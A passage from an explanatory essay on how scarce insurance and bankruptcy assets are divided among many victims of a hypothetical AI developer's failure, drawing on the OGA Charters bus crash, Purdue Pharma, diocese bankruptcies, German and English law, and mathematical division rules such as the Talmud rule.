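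In their final report, *Third Parties* (2001), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission chose to keep the rule that the first claimants to win judgment are paid first. They thought a statutory scheme for sharing the money would be complex and controversial and would cause delay and expense. They also thought courts could already order pro rata distribution in some group litigation. Parliament replaced the 1930 Act in 2010, again without requiring pro rata payment.

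### What can be said for paying the first winners first?

Paying the first winner first gives claimants a reason to sue early. The first claimant to prove that an AI developer is liable may have to obtain the developer's internal records and pay experts to show that a fault in the model caused the loss. Later claimants can often use the same evidence at little cost, so if everyone receives the same percentage of their claim, each has a reason to wait for somebody else to sue. This argument is probably stronger for AI developers than for bus companies, because it is usually easier to find out why a bus crashed.

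But the reward has little to do with the effort. In the earlier example, the injured person receives $1.5 million more under the first-come rule than under pro rata, whether her case cost $50,000 or $500,000. The order of judgments also depends on how quickly courts hear cases. Phillips suggested that the Names who won first had not necessarily been the most diligent.

Speed and simplicity are better arguments for the first-come rule, under which the insurer pays each claim as the claimant proves it. Paying pro rata requires someone to find all the claimants, set a closing date and value each claim first. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission warned that valuing a disputed claim properly might take a small trial, for example if the claimant was partly to blame, and that the administrator's fees would come out of the victims' money.

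These costs could consume much of a small sum, but courts do sometimes divide small sums among many people. In 2015 a woman drove into the crowd at a university parade in Oklahoma, killing four people and injuring dozens. A judge divided her $100,000 of car insurance among more than 50 victims and about a dozen providers of medical care and insurance, an average of less than $2,000 each, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Divides $100K Insurance Payout to Victims of 2015 Oklahoma Parade Crash* (2017).

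Finality also matters, because someone compensated for a serious injury needs to be able to spend the money without worrying that a later claimant will demand a share. A pro rata scheme can offer the same security once it has set a closing date and paid out. Either way, finality disadvantages people who claim too late.

Some of those people could not have claimed any earlier. The fourth victim in the earlier example learns of the harm only after two years, so she loses out under the first-come rule. A pro rata scheme can at least reserve money for people like her, as the Manville Trust for asbestos victims had to do for people who were not yet ill.

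The race also favours claimants with money and good lawyers. The Commissions pointed out that a poor claimant may have to wait for legal aid, while others don't know their rights or are badly advised about them. In practice, a company with lawyers on its staff might well win judgment before the injured person, who was first in the queue in the earlier example.

Paying claimants in the order they win judgment discourages settlement talks, because a claimant who tries to negotiate can lose her place to one who sues at once. She may also spend heavily on a case without knowing whether any money will be left. During the Lloyd's litigation, some Names asked to see how much insurance the agents had. The Court of Appeal refused because a defendant's ability to pay was not one of the matters in dispute.

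On balance, the first-come rule suits a debtor with few creditors and enough money to pay nearly all of them. It is a poor fit for a failure that harms thousands of people at different times, because a victim's place in line then depends mostly on things the victim can't control.

### Could the fund pay the first litigant's costs instead?

If priority is mainly meant to persuade someone to sue, a court could repay the first litigant's costs from the common fund and divide the rest pro rata. To see how far this would help, suppose that in the earlier example the injured person would have to spend $300,000 to prove the developer's fault, that the firm and the hospital could then use her evidence, and that nobody will sue if she doesn't. She spends the $300,000 whether she wins or loses. The last column of the table shows how likely a win must be for her to break even on average.

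| Rule | What she receives if she wins | Chance of winning she needs |
|---|---|---|
| First-come | $2 million | 15% |
| Pro rata, with no repayment of costs | $0.5 million | 60% |
| Pro rata, and the fund repays her costs | $0.3 million + $0.45 million | 40% |
| Pro rata, and the fund pays twice her costs | $0.6 million + $0.4 million | 30% |

Repaying her costs makes her more willing to sue, but much less so than paying her first would, because she still bears the whole cost if she loses. Adding a bonus narrows the gap. The other claimants would pay for most of the bonus, but they would still be better off than if nobody had sued. If she is repaid double her costs, the hospital receives $0.8 million, compared with nothing under the first-come rule.

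A claimant with a larger loss needs less extra incentive to sue. If the hacked firm brought the case and the fund repaid its costs, the firm would receive $1.65 million after winning, so it would need only an 18% chance of success to make suing worthwhile. The law also probably should not make a case with a 15% chance of success worth bringing, since most such cases fail after costing both sides a great deal.

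Courts already compensate some lawyers and creditors whose work benefits other claimants. Under the American "common fund" doctrine, a lawyer whose work produces money for a whole group can collect a reasonable fee from all of it. In mass litigation, judges often set aside a percentage of every settlement for the lawyers who did the shared work. American bankruptcy law also repays the necessary expenses of creditors who force a debtor into bankruptcy. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consulted on a scheme that included a similar deduction.

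The costs of a failed case are harder to spread, because it produces no fund to pay them. In the English litigation over the arthritis drug Opren, a court ordered all the plaintiffs to share the costs of the lead cases, including any they might owe the defendants. Plaintiffs without legal aid considered dropping out until a benefactor stepped in. American claimants face less of this risk, because losers don't usually pay the winner's lawyers and claimants' own lawyers often charge only a percentage of any winnings.

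Repaying costs and adding a modest bonus would therefore preserve much of the incentive to sue and leave more for the other victims. The bonus would matter most when every claimant has a small loss and the developer's fault is hard to prove.

### Germany's pro rata rule

In Germany, when claims from several victims exceed the sum insured, section 109 of the Insurance Contract Act requires the insurer to pay them in proportion to their amounts. The insurer divides the money itself, and no bankruptcy is necessary. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission found a similar duty in the previous German Act, which dated from 1908.

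Under the section, a victim whom the insurer left out can still demand a share after the money has run out, but only if the insurer expected the claim or had reason to expect it.

Suppose three victims claim a total of $12 million against a $3 million policy. The insurer pays each of them 25% of their claim, which uses up the policy. A fourth victim then claims $3 million. Her claim brings the total to $15 million, so each victim should have received 20%. If the insurer should have known about her, it owes her $600,000 on top of the $3 million it has already paid. Insurers therefore have good reason to look for other victims before paying anyone.

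This answers part of the English objection. The Commissions doubted that an insurer would want to manage such a division or have the skills for it, and remarked that it had no particular interest in a fair result. The risk of paying more than the policy limit gives the insurer that interest. But the German rule is much easier to apply to a road accident than to an AI fault that affects an unknown number of people. A cautious insurer might delay payment to everyone while it tried to estimate who else would claim.

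Under a third rule, used in Australia, insurers pay claims in the order of the events that gave rise to liability, and claims from the same day rank equally. Nobody can gain by reaching court first. But if a faulty AI model harmed people every day for six months, those harmed in the first week would be paid before everyone else, which is hard to justify in principle. Australian critics objected instead that the rule denies claimants who take the risk of bringing a leading case the full reward for it.

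### Texas and the race to settle

U.S. courts differ on whether the first claimants to win judgment should be paid first. Butler's *multiple claims exceeding the policy limits*, a law firm's outline, describes some cases in which claimants are paid in order of judgment and others in which an insurer may use up the policy by settling with some of them. When all the victims of one event have joined in a single lawsuit, some courts divide the money pro rata.

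Texas allows insurers to settle selectively. In *Texas Farmers Insurance Co. v. Soriano* (1994), a driver with $20,000 of cover had caused a fatal crash. His insurer settled one claim for $5,000 and offered the other family the remaining $15,000, which they refused. The Texas Supreme Court held that an insurer facing several claims may reasonably settle with one claimant even if this leaves less, or nothing, for the others. In *Mid-Century Insurance Co. of Texas v. Childs*, a later court applied that holding to an insurer that had spent its whole $50,000 limit on two claimants whose medical bills alone nearly equaled that amount.

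Another Texas rule, the Stowers doctrine, puts pressure on insurers to settle quickly. If a claimant offers to settle within the policy limit and a prudent insurer would accept, the insurer must accept or risk paying the whole of a later judgment, however far it exceeds the limit. Accepting one claimant's reasonable offer is therefore the safe choice for the insurer. Claimants in Texas often race to send the insurer a reasonable settlement offer, and a claimant can win that race without proving anything in court.

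### The OGA Charters bus crash

On 14 May 2016, a bus taking passengers to a casino in Eagle Pass, Texas, rolled over, killing nine passengers and injuring more than 40 others. The bus belonged to OGA Charters, which owned only one other bus. *In re OGA Charters, L.L.C.* (Judge Reavley, 2018) puts the claims at more than $400 million. OGA's $5 million of liability insurance would pay about 1.25 cents on the dollar if all the claimants shared it.

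OGA had almost nothing else. According to *In re OGA Charters, LLC* (US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2016), the company had received $20,000 from its insurer for the wrecked bus, and a lender had a lien on its other bus. For most victims, the $5 million was the only money worth pursuing from OGA.

More than a dozen lawyers were due to meet on 19 July to discuss how to split the policy, according to The Monitor, a local newspaper. But in late June, two of them settled with the insurer for a total of $3,565,000 on behalf of two injured survivors and the families of four people who had died. About 70% of the $5 million policy would have gone to the claims of six of the roughly 50 victims. Together with other early settlements, these would have used up the whole policy.

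Ricardo Villanueva, one of the two lawyers, told the newspaper that he had agreed to the joint meeting but some of the other lawyers had not. He said that once he knew the meeting would not take place, he had to do what was best for his own clients. His account closely resembles the game. He may well have preferred that everyone wait, but once he expected others not to, settling first was his best choice.

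The claimants without settlements filed to force OGA into bankruptcy on 8 July, less than two months after the crash. American law allows three or more creditors to do this if their claims are large enough in total and nobody can genuinely dispute that the company owes them. At the time, the claims had to exceed the value of any collateral by at least $15,775. As Judge Rodriguez recounts in *Schmidt v. Villarreal (In re OGA Charters, LLC)*, he issued an order on 12 July temporarily stopping the insurer from completing the settlements, and extended it later that month. OGA agreed to the bankruptcy on 22 August, and a trustee took charge of its property.

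The two groups of victims then argued about whether the insurance money was part of OGA's bankruptcy estate. If it was, the bankruptcy court could oversee how it was divided; otherwise, the claimants who had settled could try to collect the whole $5 million.

The settled claimants relied on an earlier case about a doctor's malpractice insurance. There, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that insurance money belongs to the estate only if the debtor would have a right to receive and keep it. OGA could never have kept the $5 million, because the insurer owed it to victims. But the doctor had faced only one claim, and the court had added that the result might differ if the policy was too small to cover all the claims.

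Rodriguez ruled for the claimants without settlements in 2017, and the Fifth Circuit agreed in August 2018. Reavley wrote that where "a siege of tort claimants" threatens the debtor's estate beyond the policy limit, the money belongs to the estate. OGA could not keep the money, but every dollar the insurer paid to victims reduced the claims against OGA's own property, so OGA had an interest in how the insurer spent it.

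The argument about protecting the debtor's property is weak on the facts of this case, because OGA had hardly any property to protect and its only creditor apart from the victims claimed less than $9,000. Reavley also quoted a leading bankruptcy treatise, which argues that a court should oversee the division when several people claim one inadequate fund. That practical reason explains the result better. The property argument would be more persuasive for an AI developer with substantial assets, because each claim its insurance policy paid would leave more of those assets for everyone else.

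The Fifth Circuit did not order equal shares or decide whether the early settlements were valid. The bankruptcy court had postponed the question of whether those settlements gave the settled claimants a prior right to the money. The ruling also left the protection that *Soriano* gives insurers unchanged. More than two years after the crash, the courts had decided that the bankruptcy court could supervise the money, but they had not decided who would receive it.

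A smaller case shows how quickly claimants may now have to act. In December 2020, a truck belonging to Josiah's Trucking hit a car and killed two people. Judge Higginson (2023), in *Law Office of Rogelio Solis PLLC v. Curtis*, describes how one victim's mother demanded the full $1 million limit of the company's insurance. The insurer paid 24 days after the crash, and $320,000 of the money went to her lawyers. The other victim's family had also been talking to the insurer but received nothing. That family forced the company into bankruptcy within two weeks of the payment, and the Fifth Circuit held that the trustee could try to recover the money.

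Victims of an AI developer might find it harder than the bus passengers did to force the company into bankruptcy. Nobody seriously disputed that OGA owed its passengers compensation, and the company did not resist the bankruptcy. An AI developer would probably argue that it had taken reasonable care, or that a user's instructions caused the harm. If that dispute was genuine, the victims could not force it into bankruptcy until they had won judgments, and by then other claimants might already have settled for the whole policy. Suppliers with undisputed bills could file sooner, but they have less reason to, because the proceeds of a liability policy go to the people whose claims it covers.

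## How does bankruptcy divide the money instead, and whom does it miss?

An American bankruptcy case begins with a petition in a federal bankruptcy court, usually filed by the company itself. The company can choose Chapter 7, which liquidates the business, or Chapter 11, under which its managers normally keep running the business while they negotiate a plan for paying creditors.

A company does not have to be insolvent to file for bankruptcy, but some courts dismiss cases filed by companies that are not in real financial trouble. In 2023 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and nearby states, ordered the dismissal of a case filed by a subsidiary that Johnson & Johnson had created to take over its talcum powder lawsuits. The subsidiary could still call on tens of billions of dollars from its parent group. An AI developer that could raise money from investors might face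 the same objection.

Victims find it harder to start a case. As with OGA Charters, if the company has 12 or more creditors, three whose claims are not in genuine dispute must sign the petition. Patterson Belknap's *Case Summaries* explains that Congress excluded disputed claims in 1984 to stop creditors from using bankruptcy to make a company pay such claims.

The Ninth Circuit applies this rule strictly, so if the hospital in the earlier example claims $4 million and the developer admits owing only $1 million, the hospital cannot sign the petition. A claimant with a judgment can normally sign even while the developer appeals, unless a court has suspended the judgment. Petitioners who fail may have to pay the developer's legal fees.

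### Stopping lawsuits and recovering recent payments

The petition immediately triggers the automatic stay, which bars creditors from suing the company, continuing existing lawsuits, enforcing judgments or seizing property. A claimant can ask the court to lift the stay for a particular case, for example so that a jury can decide a claim that an insurer will pay.

The stay does not stop criminal prosecutions or most action by safety regulators. It usually protects only the company that filed for bankruptcy, so victims could keep suing a business that used the AI agent carelessly, or a cloud company that helped build it, unless the court issued a separate injunction.

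Bankruptcy can also take back some of the money that creditors collected before the filing. If an insolvent company paid a creditor in the 90 days before filing, and the creditor received more than it would have in a liquidation, the trustee can usually recover the payment, which is called a preference. The period is a year for insiders, such as directors. Creditors can keep some payments, including those for ordinary bills on ordinary terms and, from most business debtors, sums below $8,575.

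Suppose the developer with $3 million pays the injured person her full $2 million and files for bankruptcy 60 days later. The trustee recovers the $2 million, and the injured person shares the $3 million with the firm and the hospital. If the developer files after 100 days, she keeps her $2 million and the other two share the remaining $1 million.

| Claimant | Developer files after 60 days | Developer files after 100 days |
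|---|---|---|
| Injured person | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Hacked firm | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
| Hospital | $1 million | $0.4 million |

The same rule applies to liens. Suppose the firm records its judgment against the developer's building in May. It loses the lien if the developer files for bankruptcy in June but keeps it if the developer files in October. A claimant who has just collected therefore wants to delay the bankruptcy for three months, while everyone else wants it sooner but often cannot file a petition against the developer because their claims are disputed.

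### Filing a claim and proving it

In Chapter 11, the court sets a deadline for filing claims. The company must send notice directly to creditors it knows about, but an advertisement is normally enough for the rest. An AI developer could email its account holders, but a patient whose hospital used the model would be much harder to reach, and she may not know which company developed it.

The bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, shows how much people can lose at this stage. Purdue filed in September 2019, when it faced about 2,600 lawsuits over its part in the American opioid crisis. Almost 140,000 individuals claimed compensation on a form that required little documentation.

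Reuters' *After waiting years for justice, many Purdue opioid victims are defeated* (2026) reports that the fund's trustee first asked victims in May 2025 for records showing that Purdue, not a generic drug maker, had produced their pills. They had 60 days to reply. By then, many doctors and pharmacies had lawfully destroyed the records. Judge Sean Lane later dismissed nearly all of some 57,000 claims from people who had not responded, about 40% of the total. An earlier version of the plan would have paid $3,500 to people who had no records but swore that they had taken the drug.

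Purdue called its requirements far less onerous than those of a lawsuit, which is probably true, but the request came years after the claims. Victims of an AI system might similarly need logs to prove which company's model gave the harmful answer, and companies routinely delete logs. In the first week of the case, a court would do better to order the developer and its customers to preserve them.

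### Putting a value on claims that nobody has tried

A court cannot pay each claimant 25% of their claim until it knows what the claims are worth. If a full trial would delay the case too long, bankruptcy law lets the judge estimate a claim's value instead.

A claim's estimated value depends heavily on the judge's method. Suppose the hacked firm has a 40% chance of proving its $6 million loss. A judge could multiply the two and value the claim at $2.4 million, or decide that the firm would probably lose and value the claim at zero. The Third Circuit accepted the second approach in *Bittner v. Borne Chemical* (1982).

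When a bankrupt company faces thousands of claims, experts often estimate its liability from what it paid to settle similar ones. In the bankruptcy of Garlock, which made gaskets containing asbestos, the claimants used this method and arrived at $1 billion or more. In 2014 the judge put the liability at $125 million. He found that Garlock had settled many cases to avoid legal costs, and that some claimants' lawyers had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' products. AI developers have hardly any record of settling injury claims, so an estimate of their liability would be even less certain.

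People with claims for personal injury or death have extra protection. A bankruptcy judge may estimate their claims to run a vote or test whether a plan is workable, but cannot fix how much each person receives without consent. They keep any right to a jury trial they already had, and a federal district court decides where the trial takes place. The hacked firm has no such protection. A faulty chatbot might well cause emotional distress or loss of privacy, but judges disagree about whether either counts as personal injury.

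Few injured people get a trial. If 1,000 of them each needed a week in court, a single judge would take about 20 years to hear them all. Bankruptcy plans therefore usually set up a trust with a schedule of payments and let those who reject its valuation sue the trust.

### Liquidation, or a plan that creditors vote on

In a Chapter 7 liquidation, creditors don't vote on how to divide the money, and the company ends up as an empty shell.

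Chapter 11 makes more sense when the business is worth more operating than sold off. Suppose the small developer's assets would sell for $3 million today, but the business could pay $1.2 million a year for five years. The three victims would receive $6 million, or 50 cents on the dollar instead of 25, if the business survived. An AI developer might not survive, since its engineers can leave and its model will become outdated.

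A developer that keeps operating during bankruptcy can also harm new people. Since the Supreme Court decided *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), courts have generally treated damages for harm done while a bankrupt business operates as a cost of the bankruptcy case. Someone the model harmed after the filing would therefore be paid before those it harmed earlier.

Creditors vote on a Chapter 11 plan in classes. A class accepts the plan if more than half of the creditors who vote say yes and those creditors hold at least two-thirds of the money at stake. To avoid valuing every injury before the vote, courts can count each claim as $1. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York's *Modified Bench Ruling Granting Confirmation* (2025), in which Judge Lane approved Purdue's plan, reports that 54,599 people in the largest class of injury victims voted yes and 222 voted no.

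The 99.6% majority is less impressive than it looks, because only about 58,000 of the 140,000 individual claimants voted, according to ProPublica's *Purdue settlement leaves opioid victims behind*. Counting every claim as $1 also gives someone with a mild injury the same vote as a bereaved family. The law protects dissenters only by requiring that each receive at least as much as a liquidation would have paid, which is little when the business has little to sell.

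Purdue's bankruptcy plan took effect on 1 May 2026, more than six and a half years after the company filed for bankruptcy. Purdue dissolved, and its business passed to a new company, Knoa Pharma. Knoa still makes opioids but is not allowed to market them, and it must use its profits to address the opioid crisis. About $865 million of the settlement money is for individuals. Reuters reported an estimate that each person who qualifies will receive about $8,000 or $16,000, depending on how long a doctor prescribed the drugs.

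### Injuries that appear after the deadline

The fourth victim in the earlier example discovers the harm two years late. Whether she has a claim in the bankruptcy depends on when the claim arose, and courts have used different tests.

Her injury could happen in two ways. In one, the developer's AI agent left a flaw in her clinic's software before the bankruptcy, and the flaw injures her after the bankruptcy case has closed. In the other, the developer released a faulty model before the bankruptcy, but she first comes into contact with it after the case has closed.

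| Test for when a claim arises | Flaw already in her clinic's software | First contact after the case |
|---|---|---|
| When she could first have sued | Outside the bankruptcy | Outside |
| When the developer did wrong | Inside | Inside |
| When the developer had done wrong and its product had reached her | Inside | Outside |
| When she could reasonably have foreseen a claim | Probably outside | Outside |

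The Third Circuit used the first test until 2010, when it switched to a version of the third. The Fourth Circuit has used the second test, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used the fourth.

A victim can lose out whether or not her claim falls inside a Chapter 11 case. If it does and she has missed the deadline for filing it, the court's approval of the plan may cancel it. If it doesn't, she may still sue the reorganised company, but if the company has instead closed and paid out its money, she can recover nothing from it.

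The Constitution limits how far a court can bind people who never heard about the case. General Motors sold its business through bankruptcy in 2009, under a court order that protected the buyer from most old claims. In 2014 the buyer recalled millions of cars for a faulty ignition switch. The Second Circuit held in 2016 that the order did not bind many of the owners, because the old company knew or should have known of the defect and had not notified them directly. An AI developer that could identify from its logs who had used a faulty model would have trouble arguing that a newspaper advertisement was enough notice.

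A court can also appoint a future claimants' representative, usually a lawyer, to negotiate for people who do not yet know they have a claim. The representative can demand that the plan reserve money for them, but the appointment does not settle whether they have a right to any. After the aircraft maker Piper went bankrupt in 1991, a representative claimed $100 million for people who would be hurt in later crashes of planes Piper had already built. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the claim in 1995 because nobody could yet identify these people or connect them with Piper.

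Congress solved much of this problem for asbestos in 1994. Section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a court send all present and future asbestos claims against a company to a trust and forbid lawsuits against the company. The court must appoint a representative for future claimants, and at least 75% of the present claimants who vote must approve the plan. The court can also protect insurers and former owners from lawsuits, which gives them a reason to contribute to the trust.

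The section applies only to harm from asbestos and products containing it. An AI developer could still put a trust into an ordinary Chapter 11 plan and reserve money for later victims, but it could not promise an investor or a buyer that those victims would never sue them. Even if Congress extended the section to AI, someone would have to decide how much to reserve. Doctors can predict from past asbestos exposure roughly how many people will fall ill, but nobody has comparable figures for a faulty AI model.

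### Victims in other countries

A frontier model has users almost everywhere, and American bankruptcy law, by its terms, covers the debtor's property wherever it is. But in practice, a US court can punish a creditor who defies the stay only if the creditor has business or assets within the court's reach. A German claimant with neither could try to seize a bank account in Frankfurt.

Foreign victims can file claims in the American case and generally rank equally with American ones. They may also have to follow a second case at home, especially if the developer sold its services there through a subsidiary. The subsidiary is a separate company with its own creditors, so a victim whose claim is only against the subsidiary gets none of the parent's money.

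Many countries, including the United States and Britain, have adopted a model law from the United Nations that helps courts deal with these parallel cases. A court recognises the main case abroad and can stop local creditors from seizing assets. The model law also prevents double recovery. If a victim has received 15 cents on the dollar in one country, she gets nothing from a second case against the same company until creditors of the same rank in that case have also received 15 cents. If the second case eventually pays them 25 cents, she collects the other 10.

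Small claimants may still struggle with two deadlines, two sets of forms and perhaps two languages. Banks and cloud suppliers are best able to manage this because their lawyers do it regularly.

### Money from investors who want protection in return

A failed developer's investors may have far more money than the developer. Some might agree to contribute if they could be sure that no victim would sue them afterwards. The Supreme Court made that assurance much harder to give in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, decided 5 to 4 in June 2024.

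Members of the Sackler family owned Purdue and had taken about $11 billion out of it. They had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. Under the plan the court approved in 2021, they would contribute billions of dollars, and in return everyone, including people who objected, would lose the right to sue them over opioids.

Supporters of the plan relied on a clause that lets a plan include "any other appropriate provision" consistent with the Code. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that the items listed before this clause all concern the debtor, so the clause could not authorise a court to cancel claims between other people. He added that the Sacklers wanted the relief a debtor gets without handing over nearly everything they owned, as a debtor must. He also reasoned that because Congress had specifically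 allowed courts to cancel such claims in asbestos cases, it had probably not allowed this generally.

Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that releases solve the same problem as bankruptcy, since otherwise a few successful plaintiffs could take money meant for everyone. Purdue had promised to cover some of the Sacklers' legal costs and damages, so lawsuits against them could have drained Purdue as well. He saw no good reason to believe victims would recover anything without the releases.

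The victims did get a new deal, in which the Sacklers agreed to pay more. The family had offered $3 billion in 2019 and $4.275 billion in the first plan. They offered between $5.5 billion and $6 billion after a district court rejected that plan, and as much as $7 billion after the Supreme Court's ruling. But they will pay over 15 years, and the victims waited almost two more years after the ruling.

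Under the new plan, each victim chooses whether to release the Sacklers from their claims. Those who do share an additional pot of money, while those who refuse can still sue. The plan could still settle Purdue's own claims against the family for everybody, including claims to recover money the family had taken from the company, because those claims belonged to the bankruptcy estate.

The same distinction would matter for an AI developer. Suppose a cloud company invested in the developer and also helped launch the faulty model. If the cloud company received improper payments from the developer, the estate can recover them or settle that claim for everyone. If it was careless toward the victims, each victim's claim against it can be released only if that victim agrees.

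Suppose the cloud company would pay $4 million to end the lawsuits of all three victims in the example. The person and the hospital accept, but the firm, which has half the claims by value, refuses. The cloud company might offer the other two their $2 million share, or much less, because it must still pay for a trial against the firm.

This may be harder with an AI developer than it was with Purdue. The Sacklers had taken billions out of their company, which gave the estate strong reasons to sue them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have mainly put money into Anthropic, though they also sell it computing. An investor that has done nothing wrong has little reason to pay for a release.

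The Supreme Court also did not say what counts as consent. Purdue required people to opt in. Some judges let a plan release third parties from the claims of creditors who do not opt out, while others refuse to treat silence as consent. Companies may also seek releases abroad. In 2025 a Delaware bankruptcy judge enforced a Mexican plan for the lender Crédito Real containing releases that an American plan could not have imposed. According to Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event*, judges were still grappling with the Purdue ruling and with companies' choice of favourable courts in September 2026.

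### Years of waiting

Kevin Higley told his future wife at 14 that a Catholic priest had raped him. In 2019, after New York temporarily allowed lawsuits over old abuse, he sued the Diocese of Rochester. About a month later, the diocese filed for bankruptcy, and the stay froze his case. He served on the committee that represented survivors and died in 2022 at 48.

Connolly (2025), in *For These Victims, Death Came Before Bankruptcy Resolution*, reported that the diocese had paid survivors nothing after nearly five and a half years. At least 554 people had filed abuse claims. One lawyer said 5 of her 33 clients had died, and another said 2 of his 49 had. Meanwhile, professionals working on the case had received $13.3 million and asked for $3.1 million more.

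The diocese and its insurers did much of the arguing. *Abuse survivors approve diocese’s reorganization plan* (Rochester Beacon, 2024) reported that survivors backed the diocese's plan over a rival plan from Continental Insurance by 439 votes to 74. The parties then had to revise the diocese's plan because of the Purdue ruling. Continental settled for $120 million in July 2025, and the judge approved the plan that September, two weeks short of six years after the filing. According to *$246-million bankruptcy case expected to end Sept. 5*, the fund was $246.35 million, or roughly $445,000 for each of the 554 claims before expenses.

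Some people would have died during six years of any procedure, and the two lawyers' figures cover only 82 clients. A dead claimant's family can usually continue the claim, but the victim never gets the money for treatment or an easier retirement, and the case loses an important witness. Higley's lawyer accused insurers of delaying because deaths make claims cheaper, an accusation Continental denied.

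Rochester was slow, but not unusually so. *Long Island Diocese Bankruptcy Exit Is Rare Success Amid Delays* (2024) gives dates for other dioceses, including Harrisburg, which took three years from filing to an approved plan, and Camden, which took more than three.

Victims of an AI failure might wait as long if insurers disputed whether their policies covered AI. A smaller bankruptcy could also run out of money. Litigation Practice Group, a California debt relief firm, collapsed in 2023 with about 2,600 creditors claiming more than $400 million. Connolly found that lawyers and other professionals had taken $11.1 million in fees, most of the available cash, while unsecured creditors had received nothing.

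### Is bankruptcy worse than ordinary lawsuits?

The law professors Pamela Foohey and Christopher Odinet argue that bankruptcy silences victims. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents and face a public trial, whereas in bankruptcy victims put the same accusations on a claim form. Losing access to the documents would be serious after an AI accident, because they might explain what went wrong. But a bankruptcy plan can include disclosure, as when Purdue and the Sacklers agreed to publish more than 30 million documents.

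Critics have a stronger case when a solvent group uses bankruptcy to delay paying its victims. In 2017 Georgia-Pacific moved its asbestos liabilities into a new company, Bestwall, which then filed for bankruptcy while the profitable business carried on. By early 2025 asbestos claimants had received nothing from the case. Their committee, a party to the case, estimated in a court brief that more than 25,000 current or potential claimants had died in the meantime. A rich AI developer could try the same manoeuvre, and its success would depend partly on where the bankruptcy was filed.

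Defenders of bankruptcy compare it with what victims would get elsewhere. Ted Gavin, a restructuring adviser, told Connolly that victims can get money much faster through bankruptcy because less time is spent on guilt and more on the money available. Marie Reilly, a bankruptcy scholar, also prefers a single deal to "endless additional years of litigation" (quoted in Tocasz, 2025, *Six Catholic dioceses in New York declared bankruptcy*).

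They have a good argument in Purdue's case. Opioid lawsuits have produced more than $57 billion in settlements, mostly for governments, and Reuters found that Purdue's was the only major one to set aside a substantial sum for individuals. No individual had ever won an injury case against Purdue or the Sacklers. So the people whose claims failed because they lacked records might well have received nothing in court either.

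Foohey told Connolly that nobody has the data to say which system pays sooner. Ed Neiger, who represents Purdue victims and once recommended bankruptcy for the talcum powder cases, now thinks the main parties' decisions matter more than the choice of court. When an insolvent developer has many victims, bankruptcy still has one clear advantage over separate lawsuits, because even a slow claimant can receive something. That advantage disappears if the developer is solvent, since it could pay every victim in full.

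### Why a class action rarely replaces bankruptcy

Federal Rule 23 allows a lawsuit on behalf of a class of people. Members of most classes seeking money can leave and sue alone. But if the defendant's money is plainly too little to pay everyone, a court can approve a "limited fund" class that nobody may leave, and divide the fund among its members.

Fibreboard, which had made products containing asbestos, tried to use this rule for a $1.535 billion settlement. Its insurers would pay nearly all of it, while Fibreboard, which was worth about $235 million, would contribute only $500,000 of its own money. In *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999), the Supreme Court rejected the settlement 7 to 2.

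Justice Souter set three conditions. The evidence must establish the fund's maximum size and show that the claims exceed it, the whole fund must go to the claimants, and the division among them must be fair. Fibreboard and the lawyers had instead set the fund's size by agreement, the company would have kept almost all its wealth, and the class left out many people with claims. The same lawyers had represented victims with conflicting interests, such as those already ill and those who might become ill later.

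An AI developer would struggle to meet each condition. It could not prove the size of the claims while victims were still discovering them, and it would have to give up essentially everything it owned. Unlike bankruptcy's automatic stay, a class action also does not stop the bank or the cloud supplier from collecting. This kind of class action is most plausible when the only money is an insurance policy with a fixed limit and one known event harmed all the victims.

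### Where English law differs

English law differs on several of these steps. A company in compulsory liquidation can be sued only with the court's permission. In administration, the English rescue procedure, either the court or the administrator can give permission. Courts look back six months for preferences, or two years for people connected with the company, but the liquidator must show that a desire to favour the creditor influenced the company. A claimant who got her $2 million by threatening legal action would therefore probably keep it, whereas an American trustee could recover it without proving any motive.

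English liquidators estimate uncertain claims themselves, and a creditor who disagrees can appeal to a judge, who decides without a jury. A victim whose injury appears later can claim if everything needed for liability except the damage had already happened. If she comes forward after the first payments, she can be paid only from the money that is left.

English courts can also do more to protect investors who contribute. A company can propose a scheme of arrangement, a deal that binds all the creditors in a class if enough of them vote for it and the court approves. The scheme can release creditors' claims against third parties if the deal depends on it, including the claims of creditors who voted against the scheme. An investor could get the kind of protection under an English scheme that the Sacklers could not get in New York, although an American court would still have to decide whether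 to enforce it against American victims.

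## By what rule should too little money be divided?

Bankruptcy law normally pays creditors of the same rank the same percentage of their claims. Mathematicians and economists have compared this rule with other ways of dividing too little money, some of which would give the injured person in the running example far more.

### Four rules for the same shortage

O'Neill (1980), in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. An amount E must be divided among n claimants whose claims, c₁ to cₙ, add up to more than E. A division rule is a formula that sets each claimant's award. Each award must be at least zero and at most the claim, and the awards must add up to E. In the running example, E is $3 million and the claims are $2 million for the injured person, $6 million for the hacked firm and $4 million for the hospital.

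*Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (Thomson, 2014) surveys many division rules. Four are enough to show why the choice among them matters.

The proportional rule is the mathematicians' name for pro rata, which pays each claimant 25% of their claim here.

Under equal awards, each claimant receives the same sum, except that nobody receives more than their claim. If that sum is λ, claimant i receives the smaller of cᵢ and λ, and λ is whatever makes the awards add up to E. In the example, each claimant receives $1 million.

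The equal losses rule instead reduces every claim by the same sum, λ, so claimant i receives cᵢ − λ or nothing, whichever is larger. Splitting the example's $9 million shortfall equally would take $3 million from each claimant, but the injured person claimed only $2 million. She therefore receives nothing, and the firm and the hospital each lose $3.5 million.

The Talmud rule comes from a puzzle, about 2,000 years old, in the Babylonian Talmud. Three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300. If 100 is available, they share it equally. If 300 is available, they receive 50, 100 and 150, in proportion to their claims. But if 200 is available, they receive 50, 75 and 75. For centuries scholars could not find one principle that produced all three divisions.

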